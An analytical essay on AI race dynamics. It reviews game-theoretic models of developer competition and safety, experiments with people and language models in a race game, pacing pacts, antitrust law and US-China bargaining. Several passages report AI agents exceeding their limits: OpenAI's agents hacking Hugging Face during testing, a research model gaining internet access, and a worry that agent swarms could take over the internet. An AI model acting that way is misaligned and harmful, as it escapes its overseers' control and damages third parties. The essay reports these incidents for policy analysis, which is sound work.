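If none of the n teams knows any capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, however many rivals it has, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. Its AI also becomes more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Teams take less care when there are more of them because each is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about its own AI.

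Enmity and the number of teams appear in this formula only as the product en, so halving the enmity helps exactly as much as halving the number of teams.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. A team with capability c chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. Losing would give it (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that careful without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. Adding teams tends to shrink the lead, which averages µ/3 with two teams and µ/6 with five.

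Armstrong and colleagues plot the risk for two and five teams. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is 1:

| Maximum capability µ | Teams | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
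| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every case in the table. With µ = 1, each extra team adds less risk than the one before. If nobody knows any team's capabilities, for example, a third team raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent, while a sixth raises it only from 80 to 83 percent. With µ = 4 and the same lack of information, however, there is no risk with up to four teams, and a fifth raises it to 20 percent.

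Information also makes the race more dangerous in this model. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to take risks. This is a problem for proposals, such as OpenAI's, that leading developers publish comparable measures of progress, because the top American companies are closely matched. However, the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Real developers could use the same information to check an agreement, and Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder.

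Both results have exceptions. Public information can lower the risk: with two teams, enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if everything is public. More teams can also be safer when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, though only where the risk is already low. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

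### When anyone can cause a disaster

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, by the economist Polborn (2025), starts from a worry within the American atomic bomb project that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If one had, it would not have mattered whether the country that set off the bomb was winning the war.

In Polborn's model, each of N players chooses a level of recklessness x, which is how far it loosens the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown threshold it kills everyone, so the risk of disaster depends only on the most reckless player. If there is no disaster, a player wins with a probability of its x^α divided by the sum of everyone's x^α. When α is high, a small edge in recklessness is nearly decisive. Winning is worth π, losing but surviving is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1 to everyone.

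A player who is more careful than the most reckless rival becomes weaker without making anyone safer. All players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level that depends on whoever values winning most.

A single player would have no reason to take any risk, so the danger begins when a second joins. Extra players after that make everyone more careful, because a small increase in recklessness improves a player's chance of winning by less, while dying is just as bad for that player however many others die too. The improvement is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players, which is 0.25 with two players, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten.

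This result holds only if π is at most 1. A player with π = 1 would be indifferent between surviving safely without the prize and a coin toss between winning and catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse such a bet. But a developer convinced that the winner will decide humanity's future might accept it. If π is above 1, adding a third player makes the race more reckless.

Polborn's numerical example also overstates how much extra players reduce the risk. With π = 0.1 and α = 30, his formula puts the risk at 42 percent for two players, 32 percent for five and 21 percent for ten. But the formula only rules out gains from a slight increase in recklessness, and with many players, a larger increase can benefit a player even when a slight one doesn't. If players can also make larger increases, the risk falls much more slowly, to 38 percent with five players and 34 percent with ten.

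These figures are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, because a player who alone held back would only become weaker.

### The assumption that reverses the result

The disagreement comes mainly from different assumptions about whose AI can cause the disaster. In Polborn's contest with α = 1 and π = 0.5, each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total recklessness. Suppose the risk r from one developer's AI rises in proportion to that developer's recklessness.

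If a developer becomes 1 percent more reckless, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 × (N − 1)/N². Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 × (1 − r), because a disaster would cancel the prize. Who can cause the disaster doesn't affect this gain, but it does change the developer's expected loss from being more reckless.

- **Only the winner's AI is dangerous, as in Armstrong's model.** The extra risk of 0.01r matters only if the developer wins, which has a probability of 1/N. It would then lose 1.5, the difference between winning and a disaster. With two developers, the gain and cost balance when 0.125(1 − r) = 0.75r, so r is 1/7, or 14 percent.
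- **Anyone's AI is dangerous, as in Polborn's model.** The extra risk matters whoever wins. A disaster costs the developer 1 plus its expected prize of 0.5/N. With two developers, the balance is 0.125(1 − r) = 1.25r, so r is 1/11, or 9 percent.

Polborn's single threshold also means that a second equally reckless developer adds no risk, because if the first one's AI is safe, the second one's will be too. If instead each developer can have an accident independently, each is exactly as careful as in Polborn's case, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − r)^N, where r is each developer's chance of causing a disaster and N is the number of developers.

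| Developers | Only the winner can cause a disaster | Anyone can, with one shared threshold | Anyone can, with separate accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 9% | 17% |
| 3 | 18% | 9% | 24% |
| 5 | 21% | 7% | 30% |
| 10 | 23% | 4% | 34% |

Extra developers reduce the total risk only if any developer can cause a disaster and the dangers they pose largely overlap. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which also models an AI race, assumes in its main case that each developer can cause a separate accident, and in an alternative that only the winner can cause a disaster.

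The winner-only assumption fits the fear that the first superintelligence will decide everything. It fits less well with incidents such as OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face, which did harm though nobody had won a race. A shared threshold is plausible if developers use similar methods that all become dangerous at the same level of capability. But stolen models and careless monitoring are separate dangers for each company. AI risk probably includes both shared and separate dangers, so Polborn's result is hard to rely on as an argument for having more developers.

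### Two newer models

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also models a race in which any company's AI can cause a catastrophe that hurts them all. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and finishing earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan adjusts the model so that three companies spend half their computing power this way and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure from an AI Futures Project scenario. The risk is 53 percent with two companies and 81 percent with four or five.

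Some of that increase comes from how Gan adds companies. The industry's total risk at a given pace stays fixed, so each added company leaves the others responsible for a smaller share of it, with less reason to slow down. In another version, each company adds a fixed amount of risk. The pressure on each one to race then peaks at three companies and falls beyond that, much as in Polborn's model. Total risk still rises with every company added, up to the five that Gan tried, because more companies are creating it.

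In Gan's model, the number of companies matters less than whether they coordinate. If all three companies had to follow the single pace that was best for them jointly, the risk would fall from 75 to 6 percent, far more than it would if one company were removed.

Polborn reached a different conclusion a year after his first paper. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda told her university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026).

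If there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dropping out wouldn't protect a firm from a disaster that another firm caused, so it might as well try to win. The same critical number affects whether restricting chips makes the race safer. Giving each firm more resources can make the race safer when there are fewer firms than that, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but it makes the race more dangerous when there are more.

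### When developers copy whatever works

Real companies may imitate successful rivals instead of calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates teams that tend to copy whichever behaviour has earned the most. Safe teams move at a speed of 1 and pay for precautions. Unsafe teams skip the precautions and move s times as fast, but each has a probability p of losing everything it has earned. Some teams start out safe and turn unsafe if a rival does.

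In a short race for a very large prize, the teams are better off as a group if all are safe whenever p is greater than 1 − 1/s. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, that means a risk above 33 percent, however many teams there are. But safe behaviour wins out only at a much higher risk, which does depend on the number of teams N:

p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

With s = 1.5, this threshold is 78 percent for two teams, 88 percent for three and 94 percent for five. If an unsafe team had an 85 percent chance of losing everything, safety would prevail in a race between two teams but not in a race among three. The threshold rises because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team.

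Han and colleagues also modelled a disaster that wipes out the earnings of safe teams. This did not change the thresholds in short races, because a safe team that has lost the prize has almost nothing left to lose. It would have more to lose in a disaster that killed people, so their "shared" disaster is much milder than Polborn's. Safe behaviour is much more common in long races with regular income. If the risk is small, it can even be too common, because everyone would gain from faster development.

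### People and language models in the same game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 340 people played a two-player version of this race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front when the game ended won a large prize, but might then lose everything. The chance of losing everything rose with that player's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

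People made many unsafe moves when the maximum was 90 percent, and no less often than when it was 60 percent. Their attitude to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the opponent's last move. If that move was unsafe, the odds of an unsafe reply were about 1.8 times as high, other things being equal. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had shown no effect, so the patterns need to be confirmed.

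If the patterns hold with more players, larger races could be more dangerous, though the experiment did not test this. Up to four players can be behind in a five-player race, compared with one in a two-player race, and each player has more rivals who might make the first unsafe move.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game and compared them with the human results, using 60 records of play from each model and 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. People also varied much more from one another than copies of any one model did.

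For the larger games, Pham and colleagues ran 180 races among three, four or five copies of the same small OpenAI model, with 6,120 decisions in total and no human players.

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as players joined, but this is weak evidence against the theories, because each combination of model, risk level and number of players had only ten races, and the payoffs changed with the number of players. If everyone played safe, each player earned 0.33 a round with three players, 0 with four and −0.2 with five. The immediate gain from being the only player to switch to an unsafe move also fell slightly, from 1.38 with three players to 1.29 with five. Pham and colleagues say their results cannot isolate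 the effect of group size.

The models may not have fully understood the game either. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race.

The models' instructions affected unsafe play far more than the number of players did. The researchers told models to act as executives with different attitudes to risk, and replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing the group size made a difference of at most 11 points. This suggests that, at least for AI agents, what developers tell them to value could matter more than how many agents are competing.

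### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume the developers start as equals, but real developers have different strengths and motives. In Armstrong's model, when capabilities are public, only the gap between first and second place matters. A leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe with any number of weaker rivals behind it, so a tenth developer changes nothing unless it catches up.

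A newcomer's motives can matter more than the number of developers. In the shared-threshold example above, two developers that value winning at 0.5 create a 9 percent risk. A third that values it at 1 raises the risk to 14 percent, because the others match its recklessness. More entrants also make it more likely that one of them will value winning that highly.

Open-weight release could make a race either safer or more dangerous. Gan considers an ideal case in which every company publishes its findings at once, so none can get ahead and all slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. Real releases come late and leave some research secret, so leaders keep much of their advantage. Published models also reach people who aren't racing but could still cause a disaster. The theoretical models in this literature generally leave out this danger because they treat the competitors and the possible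 sources of disaster as the same group.

These models also mostly leave out governments. Han and colleagues include a simple regulator, but an unsafe team it catches loses only one round's income and can still win the prize, so the regulator makes no difference in a short race. A real government could stop the team or break up the company. It could also push companies to take more risks to beat a rival country.

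Governments might change the number of players. Suppose eight companies compete, and then two governments take over all their decisions. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the risk in the worked example falls from 23 to 14 percent. With a shared threshold, the risk rises from 5 to 9 percent. Whether a more bipolar AI race would be safer in this model therefore depends on the kind of disaster.

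The risk also depends on whom a disaster would hurt. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that Armstrong's model assumes a disaster hurts every company equally. If it hurt only the winner that caused it, the risk in the worked example would be 11 percent with two developers and 15 percent with five, instead of 14 and 21 percent. The losers would then be safe, so developers would have less reason to gamble. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster would hurt the loser as much as the winner, so the two players race however bad it would be.

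People played a game with the milder kind of disaster, in which only a reckless winner could lose their earnings. The results show how people risk their own prize, but not how they would act if a rival's recklessness could ruin them too.

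## Bargaining between firms

In Gan's model of the AI race, setting a joint pace reduced the risk far more than removing a competitor did. The heads of the leading companies say they want something similar. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business had publicly agreed, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that carrying out a slowdown is harder than agreeing to one.

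In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now study serious flaws in real models.

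### The gain from racing

A developer that keeps racing while its rivals slow down can take their customers. But it loses too if its AI causes a disaster, so racing is not always its best choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

In the model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. "Pacing" means moving along with the threshold at speed g.

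A firm's profit grows at α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed, where α is greater than β. Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each firm's profit growth rises by (1 − g)(α − β), and if only one races, its growth rises by (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two numbers with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value it actually has.

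Suppose α is 1 a year, β is 0.5 and the threshold rises at half the top speed. The two cutoffs are then 25 and 50 percent a year.

| Yearly rate of disaster if the firms race | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Racing only |
| 25% to 50% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 50% | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

These are very high risks. A rate of 25 percent means about a 22 percent chance of disaster within a year, and at any lower rate both firms would rather race. They accept this much risk because the model counts only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to slow down.

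In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Take a rate of disaster of 30 percent, and suppose the firms discount future profits at 60 percent a year. (The model needs a high discount rate here, or the firms' future profits could add up to infinity.) One firm is at the threshold and about five weeks of full-speed work ahead of the other. If it slows to the threshold's pace, its rival catches up in about ten weeks. The formulas give these values:

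| The leader | The rival | Value to the leader, in years of its current profit |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Catches up, then paces too | 2.72 |
| Races | Races | 2.50 |
| Slows down, then resumes racing | Catches up and keeps racing | 2.41 |

The leader should slow down if it thinks its rival is at least 30 percent likely to follow. But if safety is too far behind, the leader races whatever its rival would do, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

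Firms can also sustain a pact with a threat. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and if either breaks away, both race permanently. If the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat works whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing.

### How quickly a rival would notice

The threat is weaker if cheating can stay hidden. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's progress only when a model comes out, after a fixed delay. A firm that cheats can use that time to build a lead its rival never wins back. In the example, pacing can survive a delay of about 3 months if the rate of disaster is 27 percent, 7 months if it is 30 percent, and 27 months if it is 40 percent. Above 50 percent, it can survive any delay.

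METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic would only just fit within the shortest of these delays, and a rival might need longer to be confident that someone had cheated.

This is the best argument for the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed, which he calls the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Information tended to make the race more dangerous in Armstrong's model, but the teams there can't respond to each other's choices. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a firm that cheats. Information therefore seems likely to help firms that already have a pact and could hurt those that don't.

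The version with a delay is too optimistic in one way, because it treats unreleased models as harmless. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, so a model that gives a firm a hidden lead can be dangerous before the firm releases it.

### A third firm, and firms outside the pact

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms. Adding a third would not necessarily change the two cutoffs if the danger still depended on the most capable firm and rivals together took the same amount from each firm's profits, but it would make the better outcome harder to reach. The leader in the example needed a 30 percent chance that its one rival would follow. If it had two rivals that decided independently, and either could break the pact by racing, it would need about 55 percent confidence in each. With four such rivals, it would need 74 percent confidence in each.

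A larger pact is also easier to break by mistake. If each member has a 5 percent chance a year of wrongly appearing to cheat, the yearly chance of at least one false alarm is about 10 percent with two members, 14 percent with three and 23 percent with five. The threat of a permanent race keeps the pact together, so a single false alarm would start that race. Real companies would probably want a milder punishment, such as a few months of faster development, but that would deter cheating less.

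Firms that never joined are a different problem. Suppose all the American leaders developed at half speed while a Chinese company seven months behind, the average lag so far, continued at full speed. It would catch up after 14 months. The Americans would have done seven months' worth of work by then, so they would have delayed the frontier by only seven months, less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Stopping completely would delay it by the same amount, but the Chinese company would catch up after seven months instead of 14.

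A developer outside the pact might not continue at full speed, since some Chinese developers learn from American models and US chip controls could slow them. Amodei wants to keep those controls while Washington seeks an agreement with Beijing. Without that agreement, a pact among American companies can safely gain them only about as much time as their lead over everyone else.

Other businesses also profit from a faster race. Parekh notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke against slowing down two days before Amodei's essay. Cheng (2026) also finds other forces still pushing for acceleration in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

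### Competition law

Even a pact that solved these problems might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like one. A company can lawfully slow down alone, but it would then lose the lead that a joint slowdown would let it keep.

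Nicholas Felstead distinguishes a pause from other kinds of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that companies could reduce catastrophic risk by testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, but may hold back for fear of antitrust scrutiny. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, March 2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to remove that fear. But *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent an agreed, verified pause.

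Officials had given the companies little reassurance. In April Omeed Assefi, acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space". But he also wanted to make sure companies weren't breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Amodei wrote in September that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The subscribers want an injunction and triple damages,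 according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

The plaintiffs say the companies' leaders made the agreement openly, with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. Using the request against the companies gives other executives a reason to avoid asking whether a safety agreement is legal, which is a bad incentive even if the plaintiffs lose.

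They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and may not need to. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding on the grounds that competition would endanger the public. The AI companies could answer that leaders who each say they favour slowing down have not agreed to anything. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need no explicit agreement, since each only has to watch the other and respond. But those firms already know where the safety threshold is. Real companies would first have to decide where it is, and it is hard to see how they could do so without talking.

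### What the companies have done

In February 2026, seven months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which bound it whatever its rivals did. The model predicts this of a leader that doubts anyone would follow. Critics saw the decision differently. The Next Web reported in November that more than a few prominent scientists had signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe, and that the statement's organisers had cited the decision.

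In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI-driven AI research, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. He says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and taken first steps towards the rest.

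OpenAI has stopped some work twice. It paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack, as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) mentions. After a research model later gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

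The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, a real setback when the leaders are so closely matched. But OpenAI was fixing its own security, which it had reason to do even if nobody else paused. The pauses are much weaker evidence that it would hold back for a year or two while its systems seemed to be working.

So far companies have matched each other's promises of openness more readily than limits on speed. A company that accepts a speed limit could lose its lead, whereas having an evaluator in the building means giving up some privacy. Altman matched the commitment on evaluators the same day. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,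 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### The cryptography statement

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. Both promised to move their own systems to newer, unaffected standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years after the announcement. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called the joint statement rare.

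The two companies had cooperated before. In the summer of 2025 they tested each other's publicly available models for safety problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Neither had to reveal an unreleased model or slow its development.

The cryptography agreement was easier than a slowdown mainly because neither company had much to gain by breaking it. Better cryptography protects OpenAI even if Anthropic does nothing. Publishing the methods might bring some prestige, but it would put the publisher's systems and customers at risk before they had switched to better cryptography.

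Outsiders are also less of an obstacle to replacing the vulnerable cryptography than to a slowdown, which one determined outsider can undo. The companies warn that "American labs are not the only research labs", so someone else may find the same weaknesses, but the replacement works without that person's consent.

Breaches are only partly easier to detect. Everyone would notice if one company published its methods, but neither can easily check that the other has tightened access or added the promised safeguards to its internal models. The legal risk was probably small, since the companies consulted the government on what to disclose and were supporting official advice. They also didn't promise to do less research, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which resembles the usual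 argument against slowing AI.

Three days earlier, eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, had used Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) to endorse the government's advice. The statement is two sentences long and sets no deadline for the companies. The larger group may have had to settle for something vaguer, though it may simply have wanted to show support.

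### The case for competing

Waltz thought that a few large firms manage their affairs more easily than many firms do, but customers are often worse off as a result. If the leading AI companies agreed to halve their pace of development, subscribers would wait two years for improvements they could have had in one. Each company would also feel less pressure to cut prices, because no rival would be about to release something much better.

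Open-weight models limit how much the companies can charge, since customers can switch to them. Open models would also catch up if the companies agreed to slow down. Members of such a pact would then have a commercial reason to want restrictions on open models, in addition to any safety reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was motivating them.

Some critics already suspect the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei may be sincere, but he said that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits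 while its rival catches up. If every company instead accepted the same speed limit, the leader would stay ahead, which would benefit Anthropic much more than a smaller rival.

Regulation can have the same effect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares three chief executives' proposals. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees, and Altman wants an international forum that certifies companies and countries. Their companies already have the lawyers and security teams to deal with such bodies, while a start-up would have to hire them.

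Companies can also compete on safety. Amodei says rivals often adopt a safety practice after a few job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that Anthropic's staying at the frontier also pushes others to race. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei partly admits.

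An agreement that benefits both companies may still be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns pushing ahead of the safety threshold than by pacing. Each accepts some risk of disaster during the other's turn in return for a turn of its own. The earlier example, with a 30 percent yearly rate of disaster, meets their conditions for this. Two companies that had learned to trust each other could therefore agree to take turns, which would be more profitable and more dangerous than the slowdown they had promised.

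## Bargaining between governments

American companies can't bring their Chinese competitors into a slowdown, but the two governments might be able to agree on one. The United States and China are the closest equivalent in AI to the Cold War superpowers. Each has legal authority over its own leading developers, and each makes its AI plans largely with the other in mind. Whether they could keep an agreement depends partly on what each would gain by breaking it.

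### Three games

Suppose each government can either pause the development of superintelligence or race towards it. Game theorists classify such a contest by how each side ranks the four possible outcomes. In this table, 4 is a government's favourite outcome and 1 its least favourite.

| Game | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Where the two can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
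| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both race |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Both pause, or both race |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | One races and the other pauses |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. A treaty would need penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

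In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the version played by governments, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause too, so a treaty mainly has to provide that trust.

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If a government convinces its rival that it will never stop, it gets to race alone, so looking reckless can be an advantage.

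*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, models building nuclear weapons and using them as different games. In its example, a bomb costs 1 and lets its owner take 2 from an unarmed rival. Building is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by arming, whatever the other does. Once both sides have second-strike forces, a side that attacks first ends up with −2 because of the retaliation, while holding fire is worth 0 if the other side does the same. Using the weapons is then a stag hunt, because each side would still rather strike if it expected the other to.

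The essay replies to people such as the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that AI has no equivalent of an unused arsenal. He says building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that stops building one has nothing left to retaliate with. The essay argues that losing control of the AI would also ruin the country that built it, which can discourage racing much as the threat of retaliation discouraged a first strike.

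### What each side believes about disaster and victory

In the essay's model, winning the race safely is worth W, losing it costs W, and a disaster costs both sides D. The winner loses control of its AI with probability p, and two racers are equally likely to win. If neither builds, nothing happens. The payoffs are then:

- both pause: 0
- race alone: (1 − p)W − pD
- pause alone: −(1 − p)W − pD
- both race: −pD

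Racing alone beats a joint pause only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which means p is below W/(W + D). Below that threshold the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above it they are in a stag hunt. The threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay says that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. But neither runs a government, and a head of state could value victory more highly. One reader suggested that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might accept a substantial risk to get it sooner.

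Even above the threshold, the formulas imply that each government should pause only if it puts the probability that the other will pause above (1 − p)W/(pD). If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, that probability must exceed 81 percent when p is 12 percent, 44 percent when p is 20 percent, and 11 percent when p is 50 percent. The essay is right that a treaty in a stag hunt strictly needs no enforcement, but just above the threshold a modest doubt about the other side would be enough to restart the race.

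*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion because it starts with a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. Its own model concerns when to deploy a system, but the essay's simpler formulas show the same effect. Let W be 1, D be 9 and p be 20 percent. If the other side races, racing too is worth −1.8 and pausing is worth −2.6, so racing is better by 0.8. Making the disaster ten times worse changes these figures to −18 and −18.8, but racing is still better by 0.8 because the cost of disaster is the same in both options and cancels out.

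The paper's "suicide region" is the set of conditions in which both sides deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse disaster enlarges this region because it makes the race more harmful without giving either side a reason to quit the race. The paper also predicts that smaller disasters won't deter anyone as long as the winner still takes everything.

The essay and the paper agree that a government should race if its rival certainly will, but they disagree about whether it has to assume its rival will. The paper contrasts itself with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and can settle on cooperation if they would lose more from misaligned AI than they would gain by being first. The 2025 model seems closer to the present situation, because a race of many training runs over several years gives both governments repeated chances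 to stop. The suicide region better describes the last few weeks before a decisive system.

Two of the paper's remedies change the payoffs. One makes whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, and the other makes the winner share the prize. Courts could hold a company liable, but no court could make the United States or China pay, so sharing the prize looks more practical between governments. The loser would still have to trust a winner with superintelligence to keep its promise to share.

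Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes the risk but slows the state down, so a state that is far enough ahead can pause and still win. They find four possible situations, and which one arises depends mostly on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be and how far apart the two states are in the race.

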